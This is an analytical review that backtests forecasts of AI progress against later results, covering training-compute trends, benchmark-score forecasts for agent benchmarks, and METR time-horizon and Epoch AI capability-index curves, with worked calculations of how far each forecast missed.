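According to Sevilla and colleagues, Lyzhov found in 2021 that GPT-3, the largest AI model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. In *AI and Compute* (2022), Lohn and Musser concluded that compute growth at the 2018 rate could not last long.

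Extrapolating the slowdown would also have given a poor forecast. With a doubling time of two years, the shortest consistent with Lyzhov's analysis, training compute would have grown from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP to only 8 × 10²³ FLOP by GPT-4's release, 25 times less than GPT-4 used.

### The 2022 trends against later training runs

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 "milestone" systems. Each had to learn from data, report experiments, advance the state of the art and be notable in some way, such as having more than 1,000 citations. Citations take years to accumulate, so the team used its own judgement to decide which systems from 2020 onward were notable. They dropped systems with unusually little compute for their time, then split the recent ones into large-scale systems and the rest. A system counted as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above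 the average for systems published within two years of it. The team chose this threshold to reproduce a selection they had first made by eye.

The split matters for forecasting because regular-scale compute doubled every 5.7 months and large-scale compute every 9.9 months. The large-scale line had reached about 8 × 10²³ FLOP when the paper appeared in February 2022. The next table extends that line at both rates to the dates of some of the largest runs estimated since then. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is second-hand. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, cites *New York Times* numbers that imply about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table uses mid-September 2026 as the model's date.

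| AI model | Estimated FLOP | Doubling every 9.9 months | Doubling every 5.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 10 times too low | 5 times too low |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 14 times too low | 4 times too low |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 36 times too low | 4 times too low |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 24 times too low | 1.4 times too low |

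Both forecasts did far better than the 2018 trend, but the more accurate one applies the growth rate of regular-scale models to the largest models. Someone who followed the paper's division between these groups would have chosen the slower rate. Even the shortest doubling time in that rate's 95% interval, 7.7 months, gives a forecast 16 times too low for Grok 4. For the faster rate, the paper's main results give an interval of 4.3 to 9.0 months, which just includes Grok 4. A more detailed table gives 4.9 to 6.7 months for 72 regular-scale models since 2012, which would exclude Grok 4 by a factor of two.

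In 2022, there was some reason to prefer the faster rate. Sevilla and colleagues warned that the apparent slowdown among large systems might be noise, since there were so few of them, and that the chip shortage and limited budgets were other possible causes. They also cited rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3, so developers could afford much larger language models. In a projection published that year, Epoch AI used a doubling time of about six months and assumed that growth would fall back to the pace of Moore's law after 8 to 18 years. The projection avoided one of the main weaknesses of simple extrapolation by including an end to the trend.

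The AlphaGo systems made growth look faster in the 2018 data, where they came at the end, and slower in the 2022 large-scale data, where they came near the start. Looking only at record-setting systems does not solve this. Sevilla and colleagues found nine records between 2016 and 2022 without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, but only seven with them, because several later systems no longer set a record. They advised against fitting trends to record-setters at all, since outliers are likely to dominate.

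### Epoch AI's later estimates

By May 2024 Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010, up from 98 two years earlier. It had also changed its definition of the frontier to the top ten models by compute. On the same data, the old large-scale definition gives growth of 3.7× a year and the new one gives 5.3×. Forecasts at those two rates differ by a factor of six after five years.

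Epoch AI also tried a kind of backtest. It extrapolated from GPT-3's training compute at 4× to 5× a year and got 1–3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 4–8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini Ultra, close to its estimates of the compute actually used, 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But those growth rates came from data that included both models, so the close match is partly an in-sample fit.

Epoch AI then ran a fairer test, using only data from before GPT-3. In that data, training compute grew by 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× a year for frontier models. The slower rate gives a forecast for GPT-4 that is 2.6 times too low, and the faster rate gives one that is 3.3 times too high. Epoch AI called this range reasonably consistent with the later models. But by Grok 4's release, the slower forecast is 4 times too low and the faster one is 12 times too high. The frontier rate again did worse because it included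 the rapid catch-up of the early 2010s.

The advice to expect growth of 4× to 5× a year can also be scored as a genuine forecast. Extrapolating at that rate from Gemini Ultra puts the first training run above 10²⁶ FLOP in May or June 2024. Epoch AI identifies Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first such run, so the forecast was about eight months early. For July 2025, the forecast is 4.5–6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a range that includes the estimate for Grok 4. For September 2026, it is 2.3–4.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about three to five times the figure for GPT-6 Astra.

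Growth may be slowing again. The largest known run grew by a factor of only 1.8 in the fourteen months from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra, while growth of 5× a year would have given almost 7. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies were spending much of their compute on experiments to find better training methods before committing to very large runs. Forecasters can also already foresee a limit on the length of training runs. Epoch AI found that runs had lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. It expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027. Without longer runs, growth of 5× a year would fall to about 3.6×, unless developers added chips faster.

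Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026 still gives growth of 5× a year since 2020. An average over several years is slow to reflect a recent change, and this one includes very few recent estimates.

### Scoring one estimate against another

OpenAI could confirm most of its 2018 estimates with the researchers who had trained the systems, but developers of closed models now rarely disclose their training compute. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that developers had published no figure for any of the leading models in Our World in Data's timeline, and that almost none from the past year had even an outside estimate. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited a sample of models and found the same gap for every closed release of 2026.

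A tester therefore has to score the forecast against another estimate, whose error can be as large as the forecast's. Forecasts at 4× and 5× a year take over fifteen years to differ by a factor of 31, the error Epoch AI allows for its least certain estimates. A single poorly measured run can be enough to rule out the 2018 trend, but not to distinguish between the growth rates that people now consider plausible.

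Epoch AI has inferred the training compute of some AI models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their benchmark scores. If a developer has found a way to get the same scores with less compute, this method can overestimate the compute used and hide a slowdown in compute growth.

Missing data bias the test in the other direction. The largest known run may be smaller than the largest actual one, so a forecast that looks too high could still be right. This makes the apparent overshoot in 2026 weaker evidence against the trend. But a forecast below a well-measured run is too low regardless of any undisclosed runs.

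Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler argue in *AI leaders say they want transparency* (2026) that companies already track these numbers and should have to publish them. Publication would help resolve the RAND Forecasting Initiative's open question *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), which is about whether anyone will train an AI model with at least 10²⁷ operations before June 2027. Growth of 5× a year from Grok 4 would have reached that threshold in December 2025. The reported figure for GPT-6 Astra is about 10% below the threshold, so an error of only 12% could mean that OpenAI has already crossed it.

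## Backtests of benchmark scores and what happened next

Developers rarely disclose training compute, but they publish benchmark scores with nearly every release, so a tester can compare forecast scores with measured ones. Early work mostly predicted the scores of large AI models from those of smaller ones and did not forecast dates.

### From small AI models to large ones

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), Owen related scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, to training compute. According to a summary by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), compute predicted average performance across the tasks but not performance on individual tasks.

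Some families of AI models get more capability than others from the same compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, therefore replaced compute with a measure based on each model's scores on standard benchmarks. Three weighted combinations of those scores, called principal components, captured about 97% of the variation among 77 AI models. A logistic curve then turned the components into a predicted score on a new task. For a test of questions in Persian, the formula was

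ln(p / (1 − p)) = 2.86 PC1 + 3.18 PC2 − 0.19 PC3 − 5.26

where p is the share of correct answers. For most tasks, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and tested it on 30 larger ones. They also moved the cutoff to see whether the result depended on it. On tasks where ability seems to appear suddenly, the components had much lower errors than compute or model size in seven of eight set-ups.

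This hold-out trains on smaller models and tests on larger ones, regardless of release date. The training set includes Gemma 2B and Qwen1.5-4B, from early 2024, while the test set includes Llama-2-70B, from July 2023. Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models. They report reasonable forecasts, though somewhat off for maths problems answered without step-by-step reasoning. But the formulas take a new model's standard benchmark scores as inputs, so nobody can use them until the model exists.

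*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts the scores of newly released AI models from older models' results plus a few of the new model's own, which a forecaster working a year ahead would not have. For eight models from early 2025, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-4.1, the median error was 6 to 12 percentage points with one known score, 3 to 8 with five, and at most 4 with ten.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, split their data by date. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a logistic curve in log compute that 98% of models should fall below, then checked it on the next period's models. They repeated this for three successive pairs of periods. On four benchmarks, the share below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%, though this means that up to 4% of models could exceed a limit meant for 2%.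 On hard maths problems, newer models exceeded the old limit too often, so the same compute was producing higher scores. Zhang and colleagues tested only within the range of compute they had fitted, so they didn't test extrapolation to more compute, which is the hardest part of forecasting the frontier.

### Six routes to a score

Pimpale and colleagues forecast the benchmark scores of frontier models from either release date or training compute. They predicted the scores either directly or by first predicting one of two measures of general capability. These measures were the first principal component of the benchmark scores (PC-1) and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two AI models' answers.

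The direct routes fit a logistic curve to models on the frontier. The others first fit a straight line from date or compute to the capability measure, using frontier models, then a logistic curve from that measure to the score, using all models. Pimpale and colleagues backtested the routes on 38 open models and six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro (exam questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They divided the models by release date into four groups of about equal size and used an expanding window, which gave three splits. These are the average root mean squared errors on frontier models, where 0.1 means ten percentage points:

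| Intermediate measure | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

These numbers come from very few results. The paper's table of scores has about sixteen frontier results by release date after the first group, not counting ties, and half of them are from Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B. Four are on MMLU-Pro. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, no later model beat a score from January 2024, so it has at most one frontier result. The gap between 0.082 and 0.095 is therefore no reason to prefer PC-1 to Elo.

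The backtest also lacks a naive forecast for comparison. Repeating the best score from before each test period gives an error of roughly 0.06 to 0.12 on the same data, depending on where the periods begin and how one averages the errors. The best route may therefore be no better than assuming no progress. Some test periods lasted only two months, and scores often change little in that time. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that these short periods provide little evidence about longer forecasts.

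They still had to choose a route for forecasts about a year ahead, and they chose the one from release date to Elo to benchmark score. Leading AI models nearly always have a release date and an Elo rating, but many lack published compute or a full set of benchmark scores.

### The forecasts for January 2026

The forecasts covered three benchmarks for AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems from GitHub. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1.

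An agent's score depends heavily on its scaffold, the program that gives the AI model its tools and instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold and 62% in the best public one. They therefore made a low forecast from 17 models run in their own scaffold, and a high forecast that also used the best published results. For RE-Bench, they had only METR's scores for eight models, and METR had put little effort into improving the scaffold.

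At about the same time, 421 people forecast scores on the same benchmarks in a survey that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Epoch AI later reviewed the outcomes.

| Benchmark | Low forecast, January 2026 | High forecast, January 2026 | Survey median, end of 2025 | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
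| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The best scores come from whichever scaffold worked best, so the high forecasts are the fair comparison for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. Those forecasts missed by 6 and 16 points, respectively. A naive forecast of no change from the end of 2024 would have missed by 19 points on SWE-bench Verified, where the best single-attempt score was 62%, and by 47 points on Cybench, where the best known score was 35%.

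*Cybench*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's tests, gives 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, but Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 Cybench tasks. The model's score on all 40 would be between 78% and 90%, depending on the other five. The forecast was below that entire range.

RE-Bench's result is the hardest of the three to compare with its forecast, because Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks and the forecast assumed little work on the scaffold. Even if Gemini had made no progress on the other two tasks, its average over all seven would be 0.81, still above the forecast of 0.73. The survey median of 1.1 is close to Gemini's five-task score, but it is right for the full benchmark only if Gemini would have averaged about 1.0 on the two missing tasks.

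These misses are easier to compare in months than in percentage points. In this method, Elo rises linearly with date and the score p is a logistic function of Elo, so ln(p / (1 − p)) also rises linearly. The high Cybench forecast was 66% for January 2026 and 90% for about December, which implies that ln(p / (1 − p)) rises by 0.14 a month. At that rate, Cybench would have reached the actual score of 82% around July 2026, so progress was about six months ahead of the forecast. On SWE-bench Verified, it was roughly three months behind. On RE-Bench, it was about 17 months ahead if we take the 1.13 at face value, and three months ahead if the two missing tasks count as zero.

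### Why the forecasts missed

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low, since they had fitted them almost entirely to earlier AI models. Their own Cybench runs included only one reasoning model, o1-mini, which solved 15% of the tasks. Neither they nor the survey's organisers knew that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for the full o1, and the organisers told respondents that the record was 35%.

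Elo was also a weak predictor of agents' abilities. GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were rated 1285 and 1284, but in the same simple scaffold they solved 21% and 33% of SWE-bench Verified. On RE-Bench, they scored 0.36 and 0.51. Elo ratings come from people comparing answers in a chat window. This doesn't test whether a model can work through a long task, an ability developers were putting more effort into.

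Both of these problems should have made the SWE-bench Verified forecast too low as well, but it was too high. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's forecast was also too high. In its scenario, the project predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best result was 74.5%.

Flaws in the benchmark are a likely reason. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reviewed 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%, below the 100% ceiling that Pimpale and colleagues had assumed.

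Epoch AI had earlier doubted this explanation. It estimated that 5–10% of the problems were faulty, and found that 87% had been solved by at least one model. But some of those successes may come from memory. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Faulty tests lower the 80.9% score and memorised solutions raise it, so it is a poor measure of coding ability. It may still be the right number for scoring the forecast, which was about the published result.

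### What the survey adds

The survey medians missed in the same directions as the high forecasts, by slightly more on both benchmarks. Survey respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress in AI, but they still underestimated Cybench by 20 points. Based on their written comments, Epoch AI suggests that some did not extrapolate the existing trend and that many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. The outdated record of 35% can also explain part of the miss. If respondents had started from 45% and expected the same rise in log odds, the median would have been about 71%.

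On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents started from the 72% that OpenAI had announced for o3 in December 2024. Binksmith and colleagues did not count that result because it allowed five attempts at each problem, and the question was about single attempts. A baseline ten percentage points too high would help explain why these forecasts were too high.

According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 people answered the survey before o3 was announced and 275 answered afterwards. The announcement mattered most for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, where o3 raised the reported record from 2% to about 24%. That score already exceeded the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025. The later group's median was too high. The combined median of 40% was very close to the actual result of 40.7% because the two groups' errors offset each other.

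Some respondents also gave 80% intervals. On average over the survey's five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the result, with a range from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. This is only weak evidence of good calibration, because there were just five results and all depended on how quickly the same few AI models improved.

### Before the steep part

A benchmark score is hardest to forecast when it is still near the bottom. On a logistic curve, a small change in log odds changes the score by p(1 − p) times as much, where p is the current score. This multiplier is about 0.05 at a score of 5% and 0.25 at 50%, so the same small improvement in ability raises the score about five times as much at 50% as at 5%.

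A curve fitted to the lowest benchmark scores largely reflects luck, as Cybench shows. In the paper's runs, Claude 3 Sonnet solved one of the 40 tasks and Claude 3 Opus solved two. That one-task difference equals 0.72 in log odds, or about five months of progress at the forecast's pace. Going from 20 solved tasks to 21 equals only about three weeks.

Uncertainty about the slope then takes time to show. Suppose a score starts at 5%, and the data are consistent with log odds rising by anything from 0.10 to 0.18 a month:

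| Months ahead | Slow curve | Fast curve | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9% | 13% | 5 |
| 12 | 15% | 31% | 16 |
| 24 | 37% | 80% | 43 |
| 48 | 86% | Over 99% | 13 |

Both curves would have small errors in a six-month backtest, although their predictions for two years ahead are very different. Four years ahead, the predictions are nearly the same again because both are close to the ceiling. Average errors in percentage points therefore depend heavily on which part of the curve the test covers, so a tester who pools benchmarks should at least report the starting scores.

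Ruan and colleagues found a partial remedy. Their intervals widened when few AI models scored above chance on a task, as with the Persian questions, but models that all scored near zero on the target could still be told apart by their scores on other benchmarks. This is the main advantage of forecasting through PC-1 or Elo. The forecaster still has to estimate where on that scale the target score starts to rise steeply, and early data contain little information about that.

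### How soon the series ends

Researchers released both Cybench and SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. Progress on it had already slowed, with scores rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. That same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic runs, in all 30 attempts. Even if it failed the other five tasks, it would score 87.5% on the full benchmark, a level the high forecast did not reach until about October 2026. Claude Mythos Preview also scored 100% on the subset, so the subset cannot distinguish the two models.

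RE-Bench scores had more room to rise at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's figures for the highest possible score on each task average 1.82, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13 on its five tasks.

Eighteen months is too short for a proper rolling-origin test. If the forecast horizon is a year, only forecasts from origins in the first six months can be checked, and that is when scores are lowest and the curve is least certain. A tester who wants more origins has to move from one benchmark to the next or use an index that combines many benchmarks, such as the ECI.

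## Which curve best forecasts capability indices and time horizons

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested eight curves on the ECI and three other capability measures to find out whether progress had sped up.

### Eight curves on four measures

The four measures are the ECI, the natural logarithm of the METR 50% time horizon, and two that Epoch AI built from results on individual questions. One of those two combines several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath, and the other uses WeirdML, a machine-learning coding test.

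In the formulas below, y is the measure and t is the number of years since the first observation. Epoch AI estimated the other quantities by least squares. The curves are listed roughly from slowest to fastest implied growth.

| Curve | Formula | Estimated quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | 2 |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | 4 |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two joined at a break, chosen by BIC | 2 or 4 |
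| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | 3 |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | 3 |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | 4 |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | 3 |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | 3 |

Because time horizons are expressed as logarithms, the exponential here implies that the doubling time keeps shrinking. The hyperbola reaches infinity at t₀. Epoch AI did not allow the five smooth curves at the bottom of the table to bend downwards, so the study was a poor test for a slowdown.

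Each test used an expanding window, adding one observation at a time. The first origin was January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML, which gave every curve at least four or five points. At each origin, Epoch AI computed the root mean squared error for the next observation and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main forecast horizon in advance, so it could not pick the horizon that gave the neatest result.

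Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. The first kept only AI models that set a record on release. The second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third took the best score available on each day. The fourth drew a straight line between successive records, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. For the first two, Epoch AI averaged the errors both by release and by day, giving six comparisons for each measure.

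Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump, and their scores then rose about two to three times as fast as those of other models. A single line was best on WeirdML. The broad conclusions were the same for all four ways of preparing the data.

Epoch AI suggests that the speed-up may not have appeared in WeirdML because the benchmark allows only five attempts per task and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on that setting. The WeirdML test was also weaker because its first forecast origin came four months after o1-mini, so it could not test whether a curve would have predicted the arrival of reasoning models.

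### How close the other curves came

To see whether the top-ranked curve depended on a single result, Epoch AI dropped each observation in turn, or each continuous tenth of a daily series, and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the "best-performing" set, so in a series of twenty records or fewer, one trial was enough. Epoch AI describes the check as approximate, not as a formal test. Several accelerating curves did well on each individual measure, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

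The study shows the sizes of the errors in an interactive chart. The next table is a small version of the comparison that is easy to run by hand. It uses the September 2026 ECI scores and forecasts the best score 306 days ahead, as in the earlier tests. The single line and the quadratic use all the records since GPT-4, while the reasoning line uses only reasoning models. A positive miss means the forecast was too low.

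| Origin | Single line | Reasoning line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 5.3 | −2.4 | −20.0 |
| 16 April 2025 | 3.4 | −3.4 | −19.3 |
| 10 June 2025 | 2.9 | −1.8 | −17.8 |
| 7 August 2025 | 4.0 | 0.4 | −14.9 |
| 7 October 2025 | 1.9 | 0.3 | −13.6 |
| Average size of miss | 3.5 | 1.7 | 17.1 |

The reasoning line has half the error of the single line. The quadratic forecasts very poorly because it extrapolates the slow year after GPT-4 and the jump to o1 into an ever-steeper climb.

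The two tests start their series at different points, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Epoch AI's finding that accelerating curves did nearly as well. Epoch AI added GPT-3.5, from March 2022, to its ECI data. If GPT-3.5 scored 110, a made-up but plausible number, adding it would make the quadratic fitted on 31 March 2025 bend much less and reduce its forecast error from 20.0 points to 3.8. A curve whose forecast depends this heavily on one early AI model is hard to trust, even if it does well in a particular backtest.

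The design can show that a single line through all the data rose too slowly on three measures, but it gives much weaker evidence about which faster curve is right. Only four separate six-month periods fit between the first origin and April 2026 for time horizons, three for the ECI, three for mathematics and two for WeirdML. All of them cover the same change in how developers trained AI models, and Epoch AI chose the reasoning split with hindsight.

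The split is also a rough label. Epoch AI points out that developers began using more computing power to run each model, more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and written-out reasoning within the same few months, so the split's success cannot show which of these mattered. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

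### METR's trend as a genuine forecast

METR published its time-horizon trend in March 2025, so AI models released since then allow a true out-of-sample test. Its main estimate was that time horizons double every seven months. METR also suggested that the pace may have been faster since 2024, and Ho and colleagues give this faster rate as a doubling every four months.

The newest AI model in the data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, with a time horizon of 56 minutes. GPT-5 came out 164 days later. At seven months per doubling, that is 0.77 doublings, so the forecast is 56 × 2^0.77 ≈ 95 minutes. At four months per doubling, it is 1.35 doublings, so the forecast is 142 minutes. The table shows the same calculation for later models, in hours.

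| AI model | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.1–4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 1.8–20.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.9 | 6.7 | About 12 | 5.3–66 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3.5 | 9.5 | At least 16 | 8.5–55 |

Forecasts using the faster rate were almost exactly right for the two models from 2025, then too low by a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8. Forecasts using the headline rate were too low from the start and would not have reached 16 hours until July 2027, about 15 months after Mythos Preview's release.

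Until the end of 2025, however, METR's intervals contained both forecasts. Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model in the table whose interval excluded the seven-month forecast, nearly a year after METR published the trend. These intervals are somewhat too wide for comparing the forecasts. METR notes that comparisons between AI models are a bit more precise than the individual estimates, since the models attempt the same tasks and their results are correlated. Even so, waiting for the next release would not have quickly settled which of the two rates was right.

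The last two estimates come from METR's enlarged task suite, but this hardly affects the comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon on that suite is 60 minutes, which would raise the forecasts by only 7%.

A constant error in the human task times would matter even less. If every task took people twice as long as METR thinks, all the time horizons would double, and so would any forecast made from them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that grows with task length would be the exception. METR acknowledges that most of its longest tasks have no measured human times, so a systematic error there could exaggerate or hide the acceleration in 2025.

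### Forecasts made along the way

Some people expected progress to accelerate, but not always at the right time. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 reached 2.3 hours. He estimated that the doubling time that year was about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and thought progress was only a little faster than before.

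In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The old trend pointed to slightly under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent, faster pace continued, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and by early March she considered the forecast much too conservative. METR later estimated GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week, near her 80th percentile. The four-month trend from March 2025 gives about 24 hours at that model's release, again too low by a factor of about 1.7.

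Two forecasters predicted the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview before METR published one. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, fitted a line relating time horizons to general capability scores. The R² was 0.977 for the 14 reasoning models in the data, and the line predicted about 16 hours for Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* started from Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours and predicted 87 hours.

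Although METR's "at least 16 hours" matches the first forecast, it is a lower bound and would be equally true if the model's time horizon were 40 hours. The upper end of the interval, 55 hours, does count against the forecast of 87 hours. METR's tasks could barely distinguish between time horizons from 16 to 55 hours, a range of 1.8 doublings.

### Running out of long tasks

On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had enlarged its task suite that January, but only 31 of the 228 tasks would take people eight hours or more. People had been timed successfully on five of those, and METR used estimates for the others. The longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours.

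The problem becomes clear in a simplified example. Suppose all 31 long tasks take 12 hours, and an AI model's log odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles. If it solves k of the 31 tasks, its estimated time horizon is

12 × 2^(ln[k / (31 − k)] / 0.6) hours

Solving three more tasks raises the estimated time horizon far more near the top of the range than in the middle. Going from 15 solved tasks to 18 raises it from 11 hours to 17, while going from 27 to 30 raises it from 109 hours to 610. If an AI model solves all 31 tasks, the formula gives infinity. A few faulty tasks or lucky attempts could easily account for a difference of three tasks.

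Real estimates also use the shorter tasks, which limits such swings, but the intervals still widened. With the original 14 long tasks, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its central estimate. METR cut this ratio to 2.3 by enlarging the suite, but it rose to about 5.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. That is 2.7 doublings, or almost 11 months of progress at four months per doubling, so a forecast could be wrong by most of a year and still fall inside the interval.

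Nguyen and Fithian say the original chart ended with Mythos Preview. METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without a time horizon. The series stops at an awkward place, because the suite is worst at measuring the models a tester most wants for hold-out data. The end of the chart is not evidence that progress slowed.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update has much longer tasks and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The update also includes work that requires judgement, such as designing a new test of AI models. METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful, though the newest models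 were rated "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" a year earlier.

Longer tasks make it possible to score the forecasts, but the new part of the scale may not match the old one. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty for AI models need not keep rising with the logarithm of human time. If it rises more slowly among week-long tasks than among day-long ones, time horizons will rise sharply without any change in the pace of progress. A tester should therefore measure some older models on the new tasks too, and check whether the two suites agree where they overlap.

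### How soon an acceleration shows

The four-month rate was closer than the seven-month one, but METR had little evidence for it in March 2025. Ho and colleagues used simulations to estimate how soon a tester could detect such a change. They generated benchmark scores for imaginary AI models whose capability suddenly began to rise faster, then estimated the capabilities from the scores, as the ECI does. They fitted two joined lines to the frontier, estimating the break point from the data. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope exceeded the first by a large enough factor.

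With moderate noise and every AI model speeding up, a doubling of the pace was detected within two to three months. A fourfold or eightfold acceleration was only slightly quicker to detect. Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the pace has really doubled, and the method always notices when it has. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

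0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.38) ≈ 40%

so most alarms would be false. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study, which seems right.

On real data, the method put the break in April 2024, with capability rising by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. The ratio is 1.95, just under the threshold of 2, so the method would not have counted the largest known acceleration in the series. The break also falls five months before o1-mini came out.

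The estimated acceleration depends on which AI models are used to measure the earlier pace. One of Ho and colleagues' units equals about 23 ECI points, judging by the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so their slope for the earlier period is about 8 points a year. The line through the five ECI records from GPT-4 to June 2024 rises by only 2.3 points a year. Reasoning models, at 14 points a year, therefore look six times as fast as the five-record line but less than twice as fast as Ho and colleagues' earlier slope. This difference helps explain why Ho and colleagues found that a line fitted at the start of September 2024 would have underestimated the next year only slightly, while the five-record line missed badly.

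Detection took much longer in practice than in the simulations. It took about a year after the April 2024 break for METR to suggest faster growth, and two years for Epoch AI's eight-curve study to find strong evidence on three measures. Real scores arrive late, and there are few records to fit.

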